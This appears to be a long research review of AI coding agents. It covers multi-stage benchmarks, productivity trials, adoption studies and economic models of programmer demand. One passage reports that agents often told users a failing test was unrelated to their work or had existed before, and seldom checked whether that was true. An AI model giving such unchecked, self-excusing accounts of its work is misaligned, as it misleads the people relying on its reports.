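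In one example, the first stage adds a command called app.run(), which starts a run and returns an identifier for it. The second stage adds app.runAndWait(), which calls app.run() and waits until the run has finished. The third stage lets users supply files as input and adds a command for uploading them. If the agent's version of app.run() returns the wrong identifier, app.runAndWait() will wait for the wrong run, even if all the code from the second stage is correct.

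An agent builds all the stages in one session. It receives a detailed specification for the first stage, writes the code, runs any tests it chooses to write, and gets the next specification when it stops. Hidden tests check every stage, and a final set checks the whole feature in the finished program. The agent never sees the results, so this is L4, the delegation level with the least feedback.

Ten agents attempted all 73 features. The table's last column gives an estimate of how many features would succeed if every stage had the same chance of success as the first and no stage affected another. Most of the researchers work at Tencent, which makes Hunyuan.

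| Agent | First stage passed | Whole feature passed | Estimate for independent stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 37.0% | 27% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3% | 34.2% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 17.8% | 13% |
| All ten agents | 62.7% | 28.5% | 22% |

Even the best agent finished fewer than half of the features. Most failures began early. In 36% of all runs, the agent failed at the first stage and never recovered, and in another 21% it did so at the second. Only 14 of the 525 runs with a failed stage ended with a working feature.

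A user who tried only the newest addition would get too good an impression of the whole feature. Of the 273 runs that passed the tests for their last stage, 69 failed the tests for the whole feature.

### Why one failure leads to another

The estimates in the table assume that each stage succeeds independently with the same probability p, so a feature with n stages succeeds with probability pⁿ. At the agents' combined first-stage rate of 62.7%, a two-stage feature would succeed 39% of the time (0.627²) and a five-stage feature 10% of the time (0.627⁵). The average across the 73 features, given their lengths, is about 22%.

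The agents completed 28.5% of the features, which is more than the formula predicts, because the stages are not independent. Agents got the next stage's new behaviour right 70.2% of the time after a stage that passed, but only 22.6% of the time after one that failed, so failures are concentrated in the same features. Agents got the new behaviour wrong in about half of all stages. If those failures had been spread at random, only about 12% of the features would have had none.

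Agents with a clean record passed their next stage 70.1% of the time, slightly more often than they passed first stages, probably because weaker agents and harder features had dropped out by then. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. With a clean record, it passed 79.2% of later stages, compared with 83.6% of first stages, so the formula is too optimistic for it. The formula is also too optimistic about long features. Agents completed 44.4% of two-stage features but only 1.5% of those with five or more stages.

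Hard features could explain some of this pattern, since an agent that fails one stage of a difficult feature will probably struggle with the next. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature. Agents succeeded 72.6% of the time if they had passed the previous stage and 29.0% of the time if they had failed it. Stronger agents are more likely to have passed the previous stage, which may account for part of the gap, but the gap appeared for all ten agents. Conversation length mattered much less, with success rates differing by only five or six percentage points between stages where the harness had shortened the conversation and stages where it had not.

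Wang and colleagues also had three language models read the run records to find the causes of failure. By majority vote, errors from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the failed later stages and were the only cause in nearly half of the failed stages. One of the researchers checked 90 of these verdicts and agreed with all of them.

Agents seldom broke behaviour that already worked. When an agent had implemented the new behaviour correctly at every stage, the finished feature failed the final tests of that behaviour only 7.3% of the time. For a user extending the export button, a fault in the original button is therefore a bigger risk than the agent breaking a working one.

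### Why agents miss their own mistakes

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in the other 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. The repaired errors may have been the easiest to fix, but they show that agents could have repaired at least some of the errors they left behind.

Nearly three quarters of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing, but the new behaviour was correct in only 52.7% of those stages, compared with 45.2% of stages where the agent's last tests failed. Passing tests are therefore very weak evidence that the code works. They are even weaker evidence after an earlier failure, when only 24.5% of the stages that ended with passing tests were correct.

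As Böckeler warned, an agent that misreads a request can put the same mistake into its code and its tests. Even when an agent's checks covered every stated requirement, the new behaviour was correct only 54.9% of the time.

In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent also reported that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. It could have checked by running the same test on the code from before the stage, but it did so in only 23 of those cases. A harness could run that comparison automatically.

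Unfair hidden tests are unlikely to explain most of the failures, although many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified were unfair. Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 60 stages in which the agent's tests passed and the hidden tests failed. The specifications stated or implied the required behaviour in 46 of them, and it followed from the existing code in the other 14.

### Whether checking between stages would help

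If agents don't notice their errors, a person could test each stage and report what is wrong. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such reports help. The researchers, most of them also at Tencent, asked 12 models to build 61 features under three conditions. The models completed 40.3% of the features when they received all the requirements at the start, and 51.6% when they received them one stage at a time. When they also received reports describing the wrong behaviour (L2 feedback), with up to two chances to fix each stage, they completed 64.1%.

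The 12-point gain is real, but repairs account for only part of it. Feng and colleagues ran each method separately, and a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In 119 cases, a model completed a feature with reports available but failed without them. In 57 of those cases, it never received a report. In another 28 cases, the model failed with reports available but succeeded without them.

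Only 15.4% of the failed stages that the researchers could follow became fully correct within two repair attempts, in some cases because a fix worked but left another requirement unmet. Telling an agent that addresses spill into the next column is therefore often not enough, and someone may have to find the cause too. The reports also increased the average run's token use by 47%.

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a more favourable case. It replaced the agent's code from previous rounds with a correct reference solution, then asked the agent for one more round. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.7% of rounds when it started from the reference solution, compared with a score of 54.0% when it built on its own code. For most of the 13 agents, the gap was between 22 and 40 points.

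Those gaps exaggerate how much a perfect check would help, because when agents built on their own code, a single failure ended the attempt and every later round counted as failed. The 76.7% is more useful because it means nearly a quarter of the rounds failed even when agents started from sound code. In FeatureArc, agents that had passed every earlier stage failed about 30% of their next stages. A person who had every fault repaired before moving on would still find a new one fairly often.

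The first check is probably the most valuable. More than half of FeatureArc's runs went permanently wrong in the first two stages, before most of the code existed. If someone can test the export button only once, the best time is probably before they ask for the choice of dates.

Better testing by the agents could take over some of this work. Feng and colleagues examined every failed run for which reports were available. In 75.3% of them, the agent had either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested something else in its place. For example, one agent tested an internal routine for merging data, which worked, but the live service still used the old code. With the export button, this would mean testing the function that formats a row without pressing the button. Lopopolo's team dealt with this by having agents operate the application themselves.

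Operating the application won't help an agent that has misunderstood what should happen. The agent needs an expected result from another source, such as the official tests in Zhou and colleagues' experiment or the ready-made examples in Peng and colleagues'.

### Code that works but is harder to change

Hidden tests also miss code that works correctly today but makes the next addition harder. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in 36 programs that agents wrote from scratch and then extended, in three to eight steps altogether. The researchers specified what each program should do and left its internal design to the agent. One program, a code search tool, handles only Python files at first but has to handle five more programming languages by the last step. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the program will have to rewrite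 much of it later.

No agent got every step of any program right. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the steps. This standard is strict because each step's tests include all the tests from earlier steps.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code in two ways that don't depend on whether it works. One is the share of lines that are repetitive or needlessly long. The other is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten separate paths through them, which are hard to change safely. Each measure got worse in about three quarters of the runs. The average program went from about four of these complicated functions to 24. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the agent kept adding nearly identical code for each new setting.

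Compared with 473 Python projects on GitHub, the agents' programs had 2.3 times the share of wordy or repeated lines and twice the share of their complexity concentrated in complicated functions. The human projects also tended to get worse over time, but more slowly. The speeds are hard to compare because an agent's step adds a whole set of requirements, while a commit in a human project may change only a few lines.

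When the prompt listed bad coding habits to avoid, the agents' first versions were simpler and shorter, but in most cases the code then deteriorated about as fast as it did without the list. GPT-5.5 also passed only 9.2% of steps with this prompt, compared with 14.8% without it. The deterioration fits the experience of the OpenAI team that wrote no code by hand, which had to keep cleaning up its code.

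### What happened in projects that adopted AI tools

In ordinary projects, people review changes and repair faults, so the damage might be smaller. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They identified these projects by the settings files that Cursor users can store in a repository. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now.

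Projects grow and fade for many reasons, so comparing each project before and after adoption would be misleading. He and colleagues therefore found 1,380 projects without such files that had the same main programming language and a similar history of activity. They then compared the two groups using difference-in-differences. Suppose two similar projects each have 100 warnings from a code checker. Six months after one of them adopts Cursor, it has 150 warnings and the other has 120. The adopter would probably have gained about 20 warnings anyway, so the method attributes the other 30 to Cursor.

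*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to agents that open pull requests, such as Codex and Claude Code. It separated projects with no trace of an AI code editor from projects that already used one. The table shows the average change after adoption, relative to the comparison projects. Complexity here is a score that rises with the number of branches and nested conditions in the code.

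| | Cursor | Agents, with no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted the tool | 806 | 401 | 117 |
| Comparison projects | 1,380 | 606 | 73 |
| Commits per month | no clear change | +36% | no clear change |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | no clear change |
| Code-checker warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%, possibly by chance |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

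The 29% for Cursor is an average that reflects a short burst. Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months, while the warnings and complexity remained. Agents produced a gain that lasted the six months of the study, but only in projects that had not used an AI editor before. The other projects may already have had most of the benefit from their editors. They were also busier and more popular, so their maintainers may have had less room to merge more code.

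Much of the increase in warnings reflects the larger amount of code. When He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. They also estimated that growing complexity slows later work, but by far too little to cancel the early gain within two months. They think many developers probably became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

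Difference-in-differences cannot rule out that something else changed at the time of adoption. A team may bring in an agent because it has decided to rebuild its product, and the rebuilding would add code and complexity even without AI. In the projects that already had an AI editor, complexity was higher than expected two months before an agent's first pull request, so the agent cannot have caused all of the difference. Two other problems would tend to make the effects look smaller: the settings file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and some of the comparison projects probably used AI tools that left no trace.

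These studies also don't count the faults that users ran into. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) comes closer, and its results are more favourable. In a sample of 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, projects reverted changes by Codex about half as often as changes by people. Quality varied between agents, but overall their code was less likely than human code to contain signs of a security weakness. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite for vibe-coded commits, which may get less review than a pull request. Kraishan's result can be right even if complexity is rising, because people revert a change that causes trouble soon after the merge but are unlikely to trace a gradual decline to any one change.

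In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) returned to the projects studied by Agarwal and colleagues to see whether written instructions for agents made a difference. A typical instruction file sets out coding rules or tells the agent to run a certain check before it finishes. Among projects that had not used an AI editor before, complexity rose by 53% without instructions and 27% with them. Warnings rose by 24% without instructions and 14% with them. Agents increased the number of commits in both groups.

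This is weak evidence that the instructions themselves helped. Only 3.8% of the projects with instructions had any before the month they first used an agent, and the rest added them that month or later. Teams that write such files may also review code more carefully or use better models. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the difference between 53% and 27%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis for others to test. The three adoption studies share authors and a method, and two share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

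A page of rules takes little time to write, so a team could reasonably try it anyway. The team should still expect to spend time simplifying code, since complexity rose by about a quarter even in the projects with instructions.

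## Whether delegation saves time and money

Even if an agent writes an export button in a few minutes, a programmer may spend an afternoon explaining the request, waiting for the code, reading it and repairing it. To find out whether delegation saves time, researchers have to compare it with similar work done without AI. METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind in early 2025, with tools that are long out of date.

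### The trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, such as bug fixes and small features, and completed 246 of them, at about two hours each. For each task, the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. They fixed the list before the coin flips because developers with AI might otherwise have picked easier work or split one task into two, which would have made them look faster than they were.

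Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI than when they were not, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Most developers chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger time savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

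Screen recordings of 74 tasks show part of the reason. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for output (4% of their time) and reviewed or cleaned up what came back (9%). They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so a lot of the prompting and reading produced nothing they used.

One participant maintains jsdom, a project of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript. When this developer had an agent write a long series of tests, the agent ignored conventions it could have copied from neighbouring files, so the developer kept checking its work and rewording the prompt. Eventually it produced three or four usable tests in a row, but then it went off course, and the developer had to start a new session and paste the prompt back in. The job took 4 hours and 20 minutes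 instead of the expected hour. It might have taken longer by hand, and the developer also misjudged how long some of the tasks without AI would take. But those tasks only required writing code in a familiar project, without supervising an agent.

The same developer found it more fun to guide an agent through repetitive work than to do it by hand, and others told Becker and colleagues that their work took less effort with AI. This may be why the work felt faster, since time seems to pass more slowly when people are bored.

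The slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Even then, Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI is more useful. Turner, who had never made a browser extension, got the Bluesky button in five minutes shortly before the trial began. The more lasting result is that skilled programmers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust any figure based on how much faster programmers feel they work.

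### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. METR (2026) published the results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so on these numbers alone AI might have made no difference.

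METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it. These developers expected the most from AI, so losing them makes the measured saving too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more of them away.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out the tasks where AI would have helped most also makes the measured saving too small. Some developers didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the average time without AI came out too low, which would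 also understate the saving.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial also describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to attempt without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore be too pessimistic for the developers' work as a whole, although it is still a fair comparison for the tasks they submitted.

Running several agents at once makes it hard to measure how long each task takes. Suppose a developer starts an agent and works on something else for half an hour. If they report the full half-hour, AI looks slower than it is. If they report only the few minutes they spent on prompts and checking, AI may look faster than it is, because they have left out the effort of switching between tasks. METR considers these times unreliable, and the error could go either way. Differences in quality could also skew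 the comparison in either direction. Some developers said they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests with AI than without it, which a comparison of hours doesn't account for.

METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. That seems right, since the largest known problems with the data all make the speedup look smaller. Nobody can calculate the true saving, because the data don't cover the tasks that developers refused to do.

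### What company records show

Two studies of company records avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. Both count pull requests instead of hours.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar agent, in early January 2026. The researchers used the output of engineers who used neither agent to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without one. The adopters merged 24% more than that estimate (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain did not clearly fade over almost four months. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived three months earlier, and it correctly showed no gain. Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is a gain on top of those older tools.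 All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare developers with colleagues whose use of AI did not change, and they credit developers' own use of AI with raising output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026 and could have come from better models, automated review or something unrelated, so AI's full effect lies between about 1.5 and 2.1 times.

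The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did little to inflate the count to meet the public target, for instance by splitting one change into three. Additional working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers who took up AI increased their output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could be chance. METR's first trial also took place in old, large projects, so the age of the code may explain part of the disagreement between these studies.

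The company's pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer handled twice as many. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote any review comment fell from 39% to 21%, as automated reviewers took over more of the work. Reverts did not become more common, but a gradual decline in code quality seldom leads to reverts.

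Other companies may have fared worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers' gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than those gains. If one programmer saves an hour but a colleague then spends an hour looking for the bug, the company has saved no time.

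### The limit set by the rest of the job

Even a very fast agent leaves some of a programmer's week untouched. Let f be the share of working time that AI affects, and k the number of times faster a person gets through that share. Work that used to take one hour now takes 1 − f hours for the unaffected part and f/k hours for the rest. The speed-up factor A, which is how many times more finished software an hour of programmers' work yields with AI than without it, is the old time divided by the new:

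A = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

Suppose AI affects 40% of a 40-hour week (f = 0.4) and makes that part five times as fast (k = 5). The 16 affected hours shrink to 3.2 and the other 24 stay the same, so the week's work takes 27.2 hours. The overall speedup, A, is 40 ÷ 27.2, or about 1.47. If AI did its part instantly, the other 24 hours would remain and A would be about 1.67. However large k becomes, A can't exceed 1/(1 − f). This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a whole machine speeds up when one of its parts gets faster.

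The table applies the formula to the 40% example and to the shares of working time that developers reported in the two surveys at the start of this account.

| Share of working time that AI affects | A if k = 2 | A if k = 5 | A if k has no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (writing code, Microsoft survey) | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 29% (writing code, smaller survey) | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 40% (example) | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
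| 53% (writing code, debugging and running tests, smaller survey) | 1.36 | 1.74 | 2.13 |

An agent that takes on more kinds of work helps more than one that only writes code faster. If AI makes 29% of the week's work five times as fast, the overall speedup, A, is 1.30. Making the AI infinitely fast raises A to 1.41, but having it also debug and run tests five times as fast raises A to 1.74. Lopopolo estimates that OpenAI's team built its product in a tenth of the time, which under the same formula is possible only if agents sped up at least 90% of the work. That team did hand over testing, most reviewing and many merges to agents, as well as the coding.

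So far the sum leaves out the work that agents create. Let r be the additional time people spend instructing agents and checking and correcting their output, as a share of the old working time:

A = 1 / (1 − f + f/k + r)

If that takes four hours of the 40-hour week, r is 0.1. The week's work then takes 31.2 hours instead of 27.2, and A falls from 1.47 to 1.28. The saving disappears at 12.8 hours, and the developers in METR's first trial were past that point on the tasks they did with AI. The time an agent spends running counts towards r only if somebody waits for it, so it helps to have other work to do in the meantime.

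### Adding the agent's fees

A accounts only for people's hours, but agents also cost money. If a company spends c times as much on agents as on programmers, the same software costs (1 + c)/A times as much as before.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour including overheads, or about $16,000 a month. The April fees are then about 5% of that. If A is 1.28, the software costs about 18% less than before, and it would cost 22% less if the agent were free. The saving would disappear only if fees reached about $4,500 per programmer a month.

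Fees grew much faster than output, though. Over the same nine months, pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times, while spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold. In April, fees came to roughly $19 per pull request, but a developer would have produced most of those pull requests without AI. If AI raised output 1.46 times, only about 14 of the 44 were additional, and each of those cost about $61 in fees, which is still less than the programmer earns in an hour.

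Heavier use can change the result. Latent Space's figure of $2,000 to $3,000 a day for the OpenAI team comes to about $290 to $430 for each of the seven engineers. At $100 an hour, that is 36% to 54% of a day's pay, so at the upper end A would have to exceed roughly 1.5 before the team saved money. A tenfold gain would be far more than enough, but another company using the same methods might gain much less. Vibe coding also cost three times as much per committed line as shared work, which suggests that having the model write all the code tends to use more computation.

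Neither sum includes the extra work that hard-to-change code creates later. If a team saves a day now but spends two days next year cleaning up duplicated export functions, it has lost a day overall, and a four-month study would end before that loss appeared.

### Work that people would otherwise have skipped

The formulas compare two ways of doing the same work, but people also use agents for work they would never have done by hand. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes an August 2025 survey in which 132 of the company's engineers and researchers reported getting a lot more done, including tasks they had previously neglected. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, without Claude they would have skipped 27% of the work they did with it. A Microsoft developer told Murphy-Hill and colleagues about splitting a huge test project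 into five files, which the developer would never have attempted before.

The value of such work depends on why nobody did it earlier. Suppose the export button would take a programmer five hours by hand, which costs $500, or one hour with an agent, which costs $105 including $5 in fees. If the company would have paid for the button anyway, the agent saves it $395. If the button is worth only $200 to the company, nobody would have built it by hand, and building it with the agent gains the company $95. The work goes five times as fast in both cases, even though the company gains much less in the second.

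If people choose sensibly what to build, the additional work they do with an agent is therefore usually worth more than it costs, but less than it would have cost by hand. They may choose less sensibly if building things has become more fun.

Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question about value. Spending some of the saved time on less important tasks would produce a difference in that direction.

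Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the first trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated its value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. In a separate review that May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey Anthropic had cited in a risk report provided little evidence, partly because people are bad at answering such questions.

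### Measuring the result instead of the hours

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 relied less on people's impressions. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data on the company's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team wanted to find out how fast the models were improving, whether people or AI did the work.

The central estimate was that the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. Put another way, Anthropic's models gained about as much on benchmarks over the past year as they had over the previous two years, according to METR in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, but only tentatively credited most of it to AI.

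The doubling is uncertain too. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier, hard-to-score work. The size of the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

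A software company can't use the doubling as its own value of A. Unlike a team that maintains a ten-year-old billing system, Anthropic's engineers work with some of the strongest models available, including unreleased ones, and much of their work has results that a computer can score.

METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as limits on data or computing power, and found none that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. The formula for A predicts a ceiling only if f, the share of the job handed over, stays fixed. At Anthropic, f may still be rising, because engineers keep finding more of the job to hand over. Outsiders cannot check how much they hand over because METR's report is redacted.

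## How cheaper code changes the demand for programmers

If AI lets programmers work faster, a company needs fewer of them for the software it already planned to build. But software also becomes cheaper to build, so the company may build more of it. Programmers end up with more work only if the additional software takes more of their time than AI saves on the software already planned.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, turns this into a simple model. It assumes that labour is the only cost and that competition forces sellers to pass on every saving. If an hour of work yields A times as much software as before, the price falls to 1/A of its old level. How much more people then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage rise in the amount they buy when the price falls by one percent. If ε stays constant, they buy A^ε times as much software.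 Each piece takes 1/A of the old labour, so programmers' hours change by the factor

A^ε × 1/A = A^(ε − 1)

In the earlier example, an agent sped up the work that fills 40% of a programmer's week by a factor of five, which gave A = 1.47. At that value, the price falls by 32%. The table also shows the results for A = 3.

| ε | Software people buy (A = 1.47) | Programmers' hours (A = 1.47) | Programmers' hours (A = 3) |
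|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% more | 18% fewer | 42% fewer |
| 1 | 47% more | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | 78% more | 21% more | 73% more |

Better agents make the change larger, but ε determines its direction. Bessen uses this result to argue against the common view that faster technical progress must destroy more jobs. But in the first row, people buy 21% more software and programmers still lose work, so a boom in new applications doesn't prove that programmers are in demand.

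### What the model leaves out

Software companies also pay for sales, support, offices and servers. Suppose programmers' labour is only half the cost. With A at 1.47, the price then falls by 16% instead of 32%, and hours fall by 12% even if ε is 1.5. ε would have to be about 2.2 for hours to stay the same. Agents' fees also limit the fall in price. If labour is the only other cost and fees come to 5% of programmers' pay, the 21% gain in hours shrinks to 13%.

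Prices may also fall slowly. A software company with few competitors can keep its price and take the saving as profit. Its customers then buy no more than before, and the same software takes 32% fewer hours to write. When a hospital builds its own scheduling system, its costs fall at once. Such cases are common. Most software engineers already work for companies outside the software industry, according to *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026).

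The model also holds programmers' pay fixed. If employers want more hours than programmers can supply, pay will rise, and software won't get as cheap as the formula predicts. Programmers will then get some of the benefit as higher pay instead of more jobs.

The formula fails if agents take over every remaining task. With ε at 1.5, it predicts that programmers' work keeps growing with A, but once people have nothing left to do, their hours are zero no matter how much software anyone buys. Bessen points out that automation has seldom eliminated a whole occupation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only elevator operators disappeared mainly because of automation. Telegraph operators, by contrast, lost their jobs because people stopped sending telegrams.

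In 2019 Bessen expected AI to automate only parts of most jobs over the next ten or twenty years, because AI then failed badly at many tasks that people do. That reason is now much weaker for programming.

### How strongly demand responds to price

Bessen estimated ε for three products whose makers became vastly more productive, but software isn't one of them.

| Product | Early estimate of ε | Late estimate of ε |
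|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, American cotton workers' output per hour rose almost thirtyfold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. The mills therefore needed more than three times as much labour. Later, further productivity gains cut jobs because people already had most of the cloth they wanted. The industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although foreign competition caused some of that decline.

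Bessen attributes the reversal to people valuing some uses of a product more than others. People will pay a high price for the cloth in their first set of clothes, but they buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose a company has 1,000 possible features, with values spread evenly from nothing to $1,000, and it builds every feature worth more than it costs. A programmer costs $100 an hour, and using the agent costs nothing.

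| Hours to build one feature | Cost of one feature | Features worth building | Total programmer hours | ε at this price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $800 | 200 | 1,600 | 4 |
| 5 | $500 | 500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| 2 | $200 | 800 | 1,600 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $100 | 900 | 900 | 0.11 |

Cutting the time from eight hours to five creates 900 hours of work, and cutting it from five to two removes those hours. Each feature is worth the same to the company throughout, but the company runs out of valuable features that were previously too expensive to build. Bessen shows that many other distributions of values produce the same rise and fall, so a constant ε is a reasonable assumption only for modest changes in price.

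Future demand for programmers therefore depends partly on how much useful software is still too expensive to build. In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Laurie Voss (writing as Seldo, 2026) thinks there is an enormous amount. Dentists, schools and government departments have terrible websites because they can't afford better ones, and many small businesses run on "a spreadsheet and a group chat". Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the number of programmers in the United States grew from almost none around 1950 to millions, while programming languages and tools kept making each of them more productive.

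That record is encouraging, but it doesn't give a value for ε. Over the same decades, computers became far cheaper, incomes rose and the internet appeared, all of which would have increased demand for software even if writing it had not become easier.

Demand for some kinds of software may grow little, even if code becomes cheaper. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, separately examined mobile apps and found that people didn't use the resulting apps any more than before. Consumers have limited time to look at their phones. Narayanan and Kapoor see much more room for growth in business software, which can replace procedures that people still carry out by hand.

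Cost may not be what limits business software either. In *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, Rutt asks whether demand for software is sensitive to price. Jevons’ paradox is that people often use more of a resource in total after learning to use it more efficiently, as happened with coal and the steam engine. It applies only when a lower price makes people buy much more. A school that can't agree on how its timetable should work won't order new timetable software just because it costs a third less.

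*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats the size of the response as an open empirical question, and it still is. An ε above 1 seems plausible for business software that small organisations have never been able to afford, but doubtful for consumer apps.

### What the remaining tasks are worth

The demand model counts programmers' hours but doesn't distinguish between the tasks that fill them. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) divides production into tasks, each done by people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, workers lose that part of the job (the displacement effect). Cheaper production may then raise demand for the tasks people still do. New tasks that people do better than machines can also appear (the reinstatement effect).

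Programmers already have some new tasks, such as writing instructions for agents and designing checks on their work. However, new tasks help programmers only as long as agents can't do them. At OpenAI, the engineers who typed no code decided what their linters should enforce, but Codex wrote the linters. New work also doesn't automatically replace the old. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's analysis of US data, employment grew more slowly over three decades partly because displacement sped up while the creation of new tasks slowed.

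In this framework, automation always reduces the share of a product's value that goes to workers, but pay can still rise if the total value grows enough. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) explain why pay may rise in jobs whose tasks depend on one another. The name comes from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In such jobs, one badly done task ruins the whole product, so the model multiplies the quality levels of the tasks instead of adding them.

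Imas works through the model step by step in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Applied to a programmer, the model might divide a 40-hour week equally among four tasks: deciding what to build, writing the code, testing it and putting it into use. Each task gets ten hours, and its quality is proportional to the time spent on it. If each quality starts at 1, output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If an agent then writes the code equally well, the programmer has 13⅓ hours for each of the other three tasks. Their quality rises to 1.33, and output rises to 1.33³, or about 2.4.

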